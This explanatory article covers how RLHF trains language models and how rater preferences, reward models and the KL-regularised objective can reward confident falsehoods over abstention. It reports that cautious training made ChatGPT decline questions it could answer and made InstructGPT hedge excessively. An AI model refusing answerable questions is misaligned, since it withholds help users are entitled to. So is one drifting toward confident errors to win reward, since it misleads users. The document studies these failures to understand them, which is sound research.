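# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in language models: what it rewards and what it does to factual accuracy

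## How a language model is trained, from pretraining to assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its output. People compare several outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and further training makes the system more likely to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. In 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to turn a text predictor into the chatbot ChatGPT, and other developers soon adopted the method.

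RLHF comes late in a language model's training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Post-training covers everything after that, including imitation of example answers and several kinds of reinforcement learning.

### Pretraining

A language model handles text as tokens, pieces that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, define a language model by this product, which for a text of n tokens is

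$$P(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n) = P(t_1) \times P(t_2 \mid t_1) \times \dots \times P(t_n \mid t_1, \dots, t_{n-1})$$

where t_1 is the first token, t_2 the second and so on, and each factor after the first is the probability of a token given all the tokens before it.

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine the probability it gives to each possible next token. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters. At each position in a real document, the training program calculates a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", the loss is about 0.1. If it gives a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. To keep the loss low over billions of such predictions, the model has to learn grammar, style and many facts,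 since facts help with prediction.

Pretraining scores the model's predictions against the text of documents, and documents contain mistakes. If most pages repeat a popular myth, the model lowers its loss by predicting the myth. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's account of an early project, warns of a related problem: a model that has learned to predict what a person would say may make up facts where it is unsure.

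Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Its training doesn't distinguish a question that somebody wants answered from a question printed on a page. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the InstructGPT models, starts from this problem. When OpenAI asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the model returned more requests of the same sort, beginning with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a reasonable prediction, since the original request could easily have come from a list of exercises.

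*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives a newer example. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, moved on to the governor of Florida, and then produced fragments about executive orders and calendar years. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, replied with two sentences naming Bush and his terms in office. Both outputs name the right president, so the base model could already produce the fact, but they differ in the text around it.

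### Imitation and reinforcement

The simplest way to get answers out of a base model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write prompts and good answers to them, and the model trains on these pairs with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. Developers usually compute the loss only on the answers, so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict users' questions. They also put special tokens around each turn of the conversation to mark where a user's message stops and the model's reply should start. According to Lambert, this stage mostly teaches the format of question and answer.

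Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of examples. Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat that learns by trial and error. It can turn a heater on or off, and it gets one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it switches the heater at random. Over many trials, it repeats the choices that led to points more often, until it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The rule that links situations to choices is called the policy, and the points are the reward.

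For a chatbot, the situation is a prompt and the choice is a whole answer. The policy is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible answer. In its simplest form, training samples a few answers to each prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable.

In imitation training, an example answer specifies every token, whereas a score measures only how well the model's answer did, without identifying which words were good or what a better answer would have been. But a score can count against an answer, which imitation cannot do, and nobody has to write the ideal answer first. The score can come from a person, a program or another model. The arithmetic is the same in each case, and the policy gets better at whatever the score measures.

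### InstructGPT in three steps

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, combined these pieces into a recipe that others then copied. They started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. The example below follows one of the paper's sample prompts, "Who built the statue of liberty?", through the recipe's three steps because its answer can be checked. The French sculptor Frédéric Auguste Bartholdi designed the statue, and Gustave Eiffel engineered the frame inside it. Using a single prompt simplifies the process a little, since each step used a different dataset, and the replies are illustrations, not real outputs.

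The first step is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. A contractor reads the question and writes a reply, say "Frédéric Auguste Bartholdi designed it, with a frame by Gustave Eiffel." Training makes those tokens more probable after that prompt. The dataset had about 13,000 prompts, most of them written by the contractors themselves. The demonstrations were short, and half of those for contractor-written prompts had 18 tokens or fewer. Bartholdi presumably appeared many times in GPT-3's pretraining data, so this demonstration only brings out an answer the model can already produce. If the question is obscure, the model may not be able to produce the answer. When the contractor looks it up, the model then learns to state something it has no basis for. OpenAI (2022) acknowledged this problem when it launched ChatGPT, noting that the ideal answer depends on what the model knows rather than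 what the demonstrator knows.

Next come the comparisons. The fine-tuned model produces between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranks them from best to worst. Suppose there are four:

- Bartholdi designed it and Eiffel engineered the frame.
- Gustave Eiffel designed and built it in 1889, as a companion to his tower in Paris.
- The French.
- I'm not sure who built it.

A contractor who knows the history ranks the first answer at the top and the second near the bottom, but one who neither knows it nor checks might well put the second at the top because it is fluent and specific and includes a date. Ranking four answers produces six pairs, each with a preferred answer, and ranking nine produces 36. Ouyang and colleagues used such pairs, from about 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers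 the contractors would probably prefer. The model receives the rankings but not the reasons for them.

Several details of the ranking matter for accuracy. The researchers generally told contractors to skip items for which they lacked the expertise. To save money, they had only one contractor judge most comparisons. When several judged the same item, they agreed about 73% of the time. For the training data, the researchers told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. They reversed that order for the final evaluation because truthfulness and harmlessness were, in their words, "what we really care about". They didn't reverse it in training because that would have meant deciding when a model should refuse a request, which they left to later work.

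The last step is reinforcement learning, which uses no new human labels. The policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model and receives prompts from a set of about 31,000. It writes an answer about the Statue of Liberty, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident details with dates, the policy learns to produce more of them, whether or not the dates are right. A penalty discourages the policy from straying far from the fine-tuned model. The researchers ran 256,000 rounds of answering and scoring, roughly eight per prompt. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved model and repeat the process, though most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from models that had only been through the first step.

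The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the introductory text that best made GPT-3 behave like an assistant, but even when GPT-3 was given that text, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one such unit is a million billion operations per second for a day), against 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. OpenAI argued that so little additional training could teach the model little that was new, and that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

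### Where the method came from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback was used to train programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots before it was applied to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips of a program doing these tasks, each one to two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. They trained a reward model on the choices and trained the program to score well on it. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to demonstrate and hard to define in code but easy to recognise. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2. With 60,000 comparisons, their model learned to summarise articles mostly by copying sentences from them, perhaps partly because some raters treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. In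 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used the method for summaries of Reddit posts. OpenAI reported that a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained with human feedback outperformed one with 12 billion that had only imitated examples. The raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models' summaries grew to the maximum length.

ChatGPT then made these three steps the standard way to post-train a language model. OpenAI said at the launch that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Lambert, who built an RLHF team at that time, recalls that many companies doubted they needed the reinforcement learning step and thought fine-tuning on examples was enough. In his account, the companies that adopted RLHF early ended up ahead.

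### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

A hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated falsehood produced by a model. For example, a user asks when a small town's library opens on Sundays, and the model replies "10 a.m. to 4 p.m." although the library is closed all day. Ouyang and colleagues used the word more narrowly. They found that InstructGPT hallucinated in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3, but they counted only tasks like summarising, where the output should add nothing to the text in the prompt. A rater can check that kind of answer by reading the prompt. To check the answer about the library, the rater has to know the opening hours or look them up, so the drop from 41% to 21% is weak evidence about questions like that.

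An abstention, such as "I don't know that library's hours," is an answer that declines to assert anything. When Ouyang and colleagues told their models to reply "I have no comment" if uncertain, the InstructGPT models tended to avoid false statements by saying little, and did so more reliably than GPT-3. But OpenAI found that training ChatGPT to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

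Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Too little confidence is as much a failure as too much. One InstructGPT model, asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened partly because they had told contractors to reward humility, and the reward model had probably learned to favour hedging.

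In the ChatGPT launch post, the first reason OpenAI gave for the model's convincing but wrong answers was that "during RL training, there's currently no source of truth". According to The Decoder, John Schulman, an InstructGPT researcher, has described the human approval behind RLHF as a matter of "what's convincing, what sounds right". Still, a contractor who ranks four answers about the Statue of Liberty may know who built it, or may look it up. At which of these steps, if any, is the answer checked against the facts?

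## How human comparisons become a reward score

In the InstructGPT recipe, after the demonstrations are written, only the people who rank answers can check whether an answer matches the facts. Whether training rewards true answers therefore depends on what these raters notice and how much of it the reward model can learn to detect from the text alone.

### The raters and their instructions

Ouyang and colleagues recruited their raters through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. A screening test assessed how well applicants spotted sensitive text, how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own, how they answered sensitive prompts, and which groups' sensitivities they felt able to judge. No part of the test directly measured factual knowledge, although applicants who ranked confident but false answers highly would presumably have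 disagreed with the researchers. Of the nineteen raters who answered a survey, most came from the United States or Southeast Asia, and three-quarters were under 35.

Raters saw a prompt with an answer beside it. They scored the answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the answers to that prompt, and the reward model learned only from these rankings. A clock on the page counted the total time. The excerpt of the instructions that OpenAI published doesn't set a time limit or advise raters on looking up facts. Raters could evidently use outside tools, though, since some ran simple prompts in unfamiliar languages through a translation service.

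The same excerpt defines a truthful answer as one that is accurate and doesn't mislead the user. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer has to reject the premise rather than say "It's not totally clear." For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness matter more than helpfulness. A rater may rank a more helpful answer first only if it is much more helpful, is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and doesn't concern a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, raters choose the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

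Those rules are for the final evaluation, but the instructions for the training comparisons put helpfulness first. A rater correctly following them could rank a useful answer containing a mistake above "I'm not sure who built it", which is truthful but unhelpful. So part of any preference for confident answers in this dataset may come from the instructions rather than from raters' errors.

The agreement rate of about 73% measures how often two raters chose the same answer, whether or not it was true. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group without screening them, and its members agreed slightly more often (77.3%). *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback, points out that even unanimous raters may all be wrong, because people share certain biases in reasoning.

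### From choices to scores

Researchers build the reward model from a language model. They remove the last layer, which produces the token probabilities, and train the rest to output a single number, the score r. InstructGPT used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, partly because training a larger one could be unstable. The reward model therefore presumably stored fewer facts than the larger policy whose answers it scored.

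To get from rankings to scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It links the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B to the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. For each pair in the data, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

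$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

The loss is about 0.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other answer and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so training changes the parameters more in the second case. Ouyang and colleagues processed all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses. When they shuffled the pairs into one dataset instead, the reward model overfitted because pairs from the same ranking repeat the same answers.

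Now suppose that raters compare a confident answer with "I don't know", and that 82% of them prefer the confident one. Each choice of the confident answer widens the score gap in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), and each choice of "I don't know" narrows it in proportion to σ(gap). The two pressures balance when

$$0.82 \times (1 - \sigma(\text{gap})) = 0.18 \times \sigma(\text{gap}), \quad \text{so} \quad \sigma(\text{gap}) = 0.82 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{gap} = \ln\frac{0.82}{0.18} \approx 1.5$$

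With no gap, the average loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.47 at a gap of 1.5 points, then rises to 0.91 at 5 points because the loss on the 18% who chose otherwise becomes large. This split is realistic, since two raters drawn at random from it would agree about 70% of the time, close to the rate in the InstructGPT data. Most InstructGPT comparisons had a single rater, so the 82% wouldn't appear on any one prompt, and the reward model would learn it from many similar pairs.

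The calculation uses only the raters' choices, so if they can't tell whether the confident answer is true, it scores 1.5 points higher than "I don't know" either way. Suppose instead that they check, and choose the confident answer 95% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false. Those rates correspond to gaps of about 2.9 and −0.8 points, and the reward model can learn both if it can distinguish true answers from false ones. If it can't, it has to fit one gap to all of them. With equal numbers of true and false answers, raters choose the confident answer 62.5% of the time overall, which gives a gap of about 0.5, so false confident answers still score higher than "I don't know".

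The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 points to every answer changes no probability, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it afterwards so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. A high score therefore doesn't show that an answer is true or even good. If all the answers to a prompt are false, one of them still scores highest. The size of a gap also doesn't show how much better one answer is, because rankings don't record that, as *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) notes in comparing them with ratings. The gap reflects how consistently people choose one answer, so a slight advantage in tone that nearly everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a serious error that few notice.

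Raters who differ are averaged in the same way. If half of them are specialists who prefer answer A 90% of the time, and half are laypeople who prefer it 20% of the time, the reward model sees 55% and learns a gap of 0.2, which describes neither group. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same reasoning to one person at different times. They write the preference that reaches the reward model as an average over the raters' states, s, such as being rested or under strain:

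$$\bar{p}(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,p_s(A \text{ preferred to } B)\,\big]$$

If raters' moods vary independently and their underlying judgement is stable, the effects of mood mostly cancel out as comparisons accumulate. But if a stressful job pushes many judgements in the same direction for months, more data won't remove the shift, and checks on agreement may not reveal it because the raters shift together. This effect of job stress is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out five predictions and a plan for testing them but report no results, and they acknowledge that most public evidence of strain among such workers comes from content moderation rather than ranking.

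In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions rather than being random. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That is a large effect, but it concerns judgements of harm, where people may have no settled opinion to report, which is less of a concern for factual questions such as the date of a battle.

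To test how well a reward model learns what raters want, Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the raters left out 69.6% of the time. Since two raters agreed only 72.6% of the time, the reward model was about as good at predicting a rater's choice as another rater. A reward model is also well calibrated if, for example, answers it gives an 82% chance of winning do win 82% of the time. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that this kind of calibration correlates strongly but not perfectly with accuracy on a reward-model benchmark. But even a reward model perfectly calibrated to people's preferences could give a popular falsehood the higher score.

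### Errors that raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much factual errors affect people's ratings. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in models' answers, and a separate group gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, and factual errors lowered it by much less.

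Their next experiment tested whether tone makes errors harder to see. Hidden instructions made the models write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The figures exclude refusals.

| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
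|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had about twice as many errors as the cautious ones, but crowdworkers reported less than a third as many. The cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The percentages describe models from 2023 and are rough, because the 300 checked answers were split among five writing styles. Still, the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide for sampling error to explain.

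The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they may have lacked the time. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and the median worker made more than £13 an hour, so that worker spent less than three minutes reading two answers and looking for seven kinds of error in each.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports a similar pattern in comparison data collected for RLHF, where human raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty. In the example above, that bias would widen the gap between a confident answer and "I don't know" even if raters never mistook a false answer for a true one.

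### What the reward model adds

A reward model can exaggerate its raters' preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature, such as length, list formatting, jargon or vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They used 100 questions per feature, had three people judge each pair, and compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models.

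Overall, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The rate was above 50% for both jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% for lists, because people liked lists too. These features had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a moderate positive one with the reward models' (+0.36). Vagueness bears most on accuracy. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove false.

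They then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. When only one was a list, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 54.4% rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.18 points in favour of jargon. If two answers are otherwise equal, that gap means the one with jargon always scores higher. A slight preference among raters can thus become a consistent one in the scores, which may account for some of the exaggeration. The conflict rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5% when the reward models were retrained on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature lost.

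Newer reward models still prefer confident wording. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them close to the best available. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. All five models tended to score a hedged wrong answer below an unhedged wrong one, even though the hedge at least warns the user. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

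The oldest of the five models favoured long correct answers over short ones. Developers of newer models had curated their data to remove that preference, but several overcorrected, and their models sometimes scored a concise wrong solution to a maths problem above a long correct one. InstructGPT's excessive hedging is another overcorrection, if Ouyang and colleagues were right that it came from telling raters to reward humility. Developers can evidently change these preferences through the data and the instructions to raters, though not always by the right amount.

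### How often the accurate answer wins

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that directly tests whether reward models can pick out an accurate answer. Its factuality part has 475 prompts from real users, each paired with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. Some of the inaccurate answers contain models' natural mistakes, and others come from models that the researchers told to slip in subtle errors. Random guessing would score 25%.

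The best factuality score in the table was 87.2%, from a language model used as a judge. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the highest overall average on the benchmark, scored 84.6% on factuality. Most of the other leading systems scored between 67% and 83%. These results are far above chance, so reward models respond to accuracy. But even at 84.6%, an inaccurate answer gets the highest score on roughly one prompt in six, and reinforcement learning on those prompts would push the policy towards the error.

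Two language models labeled the accuracy of the answers in this test. Malik and colleagues used an answer only if both models independently gave it the same label, and they spot-checked the results. If both models made the same mistake, the label would be wrong.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. They flagged questions on which stronger models were more likely to disagree with the official answer. One flagged question is about business etiquette in Japan. Its official best answer includes the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, while the answer marked as worse covers hierarchy, formal titles and punctuality.

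Their audit also casts doubt on the 84.6%. On items with apparently wrong labels, the same Skywork model agreed with the label 78% of the time, against 38% for comparable reward models. A model that judged the answers themselves should have disagreed with most of those labels. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that it was tuned to do well on them, but their data can't show which. Either would mean that its benchmark scores overstate its ability. They also found that reward models did relatively worse on factual multiple-choice tests than on tests of preference. The difference was modest, and their examples are sets of math problems, so this is only indirect evidence about questions such as who built a statue.

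*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives an example of a reward model's score changing as the model processes a factual answer. When the question was the capital of Italy, "Rome" got the highest score. Adding "also known as The Eternal City" first lowered the score, which partly recovered once the phrase turned out to be correct. Adding "also known as The City of Love" also lowered it. This is a favourable case, because the reward model had 32 billion parameters and the fact is very well known.

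### Raters with time, sources or expertise

Defenders of human feedback can reply that these failures come from hurried raters, and that people with enough time, good sources or relevant expertise do reward accuracy. The study by Hosking and colleagues partly supports this. The researchers found errors in about a quarter of the assertive answers, so a careful reader could find them. They suggest using trained raters with an incentive to be careful, but they didn't test this. Because the researchers differed from the crowdworkers in time, motivation and expertise, their results can't show which of these made the difference.

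For most of the features, the raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study worked under better conditions. They had passed a qualifying test, were paid $15 an hour, and had to justify each choice in writing. As a group, they slightly disfavoured the features that the reward models favoured. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for fluent wrong answers as a known source of error in comparison data and recommends fact-checking, expert raters and answers grounded in retrieved sources.

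Even ordinary comparisons seem to contain some information about truth. Ouyang and colleagues found small but significant gains in truthful and informative answers over GPT-3 for most sizes of InstructGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat popular falsehoods. Reducing reward models' bias towards formatting may also help. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), this made the language models trained with those reward models more truthful on TruthfulQA in three of four settings.

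Checking answers carefully takes a lot of work, but it is possible. Checking four answers to each of the 33,000 InstructGPT prompts, at five minutes per answer, would take 11,000 hours, or about seven working weeks for each of 40 contractors. Obscure facts would take longer, and some checks would need specialists.

Better rating solves only part of the problem, because the reward model receives the prompt and the answer but not the sources the rater consulted. A rater can phone a small town's library to check whether it opens on Sundays, and reject an answer that gets this wrong. The reward model learns that this answer lost, but if its training data didn't contain another library's hours, it can only score an answer about them by how similar answers usually did in comparisons.

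## What the reinforcement learning step maximises

In the last step of the InstructGPT recipe, the reward model's score is the only new information the policy gets about what people want. The step's objective has an exact solution, so we can calculate how a given set of scores changes the probability of true answers, false answers and "I don't know".

### The objective

Let x be a prompt, y an answer and r(x, y) the reward model's score. The policy gives each answer a probability π(y|x). The reference model, usually a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model from which the policy started, gives it π_ref(y|x). Training looks for the policy with the highest value of

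$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The inner expectation is the average score of the answers the policy writes. As Lambert points out, the score belongs to the whole answer, so one number covers every fact and every turn of phrase in it. The rest is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

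$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models give each answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that are rare under the reference model. It is measured in nats, the equivalent of bits for natural logarithms. The coefficient β is the number of reward points subtracted for each nat of divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

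Some papers use β differently. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, multiply the penalty by 1/β, so a larger β lets the policy move further. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) multiplies the reward by 1 − β and the penalty by β.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. Without the penalty, this repetition would arise even with a perfect reward model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that a policy that maximises expected reward alone puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, or on several if they tie.

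### The best possible policy

For a single prompt, the policy that maximises J is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{w(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad w(x,y) = \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} w(x,y)$$

Each answer's weight w is its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, and dividing by Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r(x, y) = β ln(π\*/π_ref) + β ln Z. Putting this in place of r in the objective, the terms with π_ref cancel and leave

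$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so J is highest when π equals π\*.

Suppose a user asks about the Sunday hours of a small town's library. The reference model gives a false time 30% of the time, the true time 10% of the time, and "I don't know" the remaining 60%. Both assertions score 1.5 and "I don't know" scores 0, which is the gap that results when 82% of raters choose the confident answer and nobody can tell whether it is true. Let β be 0.5. Each assertion's probability is then multiplied by exp(1.5/0.5), or about 20.1, and that of "I don't know" by exp(0), which is 1:

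- false: 0.30 × 20.1 = 6.03
- true: 0.10 × 20.1 = 2.01
- "I don't know": 0.60 × 1 = 0.60

These add up to 8.64, and dividing each by that total gives about 70%, 23% and 7%. Assertions rise from 40% to 93% of answers, and the odds of a false assertion to a true one are still 3 to 1.

The next table compares this optimum with some other policies.

| Policy | False | True | "I don't know" | Expected reward | KL (nats) | J |
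|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Optimum | 70% | 23% | 7% | 1.40 | 0.64 | 1.08 |
| Never abstains, same odds | 75% | 25% | 0% | 1.50 | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| Always false | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| Always true | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.50 | 2.30 | 0.35 |

A policy that always gave the right hours would score lower on this objective than one that always gave wrong hours, and lower than the reference model with no further training. It earns the same reward as the always-false policy but incurs a larger penalty, because the reference model gave the true answer less often than false ones. Eliminating abstention requires a divergence of only 0.92 nats from the reference model, even though that model abstained more than half the time.

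In this example, a test that counts only correct answers would be misleading. It would show an improvement from 10% to 23%, but false answers also rise from 30% to 70%, and an assertion from the trained model is no more likely to be true than one from the reference model.

For any two answers a and b, dividing one optimal probability by the other removes Z:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a) - r(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

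When the two scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and the relative odds of the two answers are the same as in the reference model. So a reward that gives a true and a false answer the same score can't make the true one more likely relative to the false one, however long training runs. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) point out this property in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* for two correct solutions to the same problem, where it is welcome because it preserves variety, but the algebra is the same when one of the answers is false.

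A reward that does separate true answers from false ones can make nearly all the answers true. Suppose the reward model has learned the two gaps calculated earlier for raters who check, 2.9 points for the true answer and −0.8 for the false one. With the same reference model and β, the optimum is 98% true answers, under 2% abstentions and about 0.2% false answers. The true answer needs a lead of only 0.55 points (β ln 3) to become as likely as the false one.

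The effect of a score also depends on how likely the reference model is to give that answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but at β = 0.5 an answer that appears once in a million attempts would need to score about 6.9 points more than a near-certain answer to become equally likely. In practice, the policy would probably never write the rare answer during training, so it would never receive a score.

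Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, in which a person revises a prior belief in the light of evidence. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence, and π\* is the revised belief. In the library example, the evidence favours an assertion over "I don't know" by 20 to 1 but doesn't indicate which time is right. A larger β makes the evidence count for less, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as a modest update. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that this reading gives little help in choosing β.

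The reward model's scores combine the preferences of raters who know different amounts. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when the reward model isn't given something that affects the choices, such as who the rater was, its scores rank answers by Borda count, which is each answer's average share of wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. Suppose 40% of raters know a library's hours and rank the true answer first, "I don't know" second and the false answer last, while the other 60% rank the false answer first, the true one second and "I don't know" last. The true answer wins 40% of its comparisons with the false one and all of its comparisons with "I don't know", an average of 70%. The false answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so the true answer gets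 the higher score even though most raters prefer the false one. If only 30% of raters know the hours, the averages are 65% for the true answer and 70% for the false one, so the false answer scores higher.

### PPO, DPO and best-of-N

For a real model, Z is a sum over every possible answer, and no computer can work it out. Developers approach the optimum indirectly.

In PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, the policy generates an answer and receives a reward equal to the answer's score minus β ln(π/π_ref). The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so this logarithm is a sum over tokens. Each token therefore has its own share of the penalty, while the score is added only at the end. PPO compares the total reward with an estimate of what the policy usually receives on that prompt, then makes the answer's tokens more likely if the answer did better and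 less likely if it did worse. It also limits ("clips") how much each update can gain by changing a token's probability, because a large step based on a few samples could ruin the policy.

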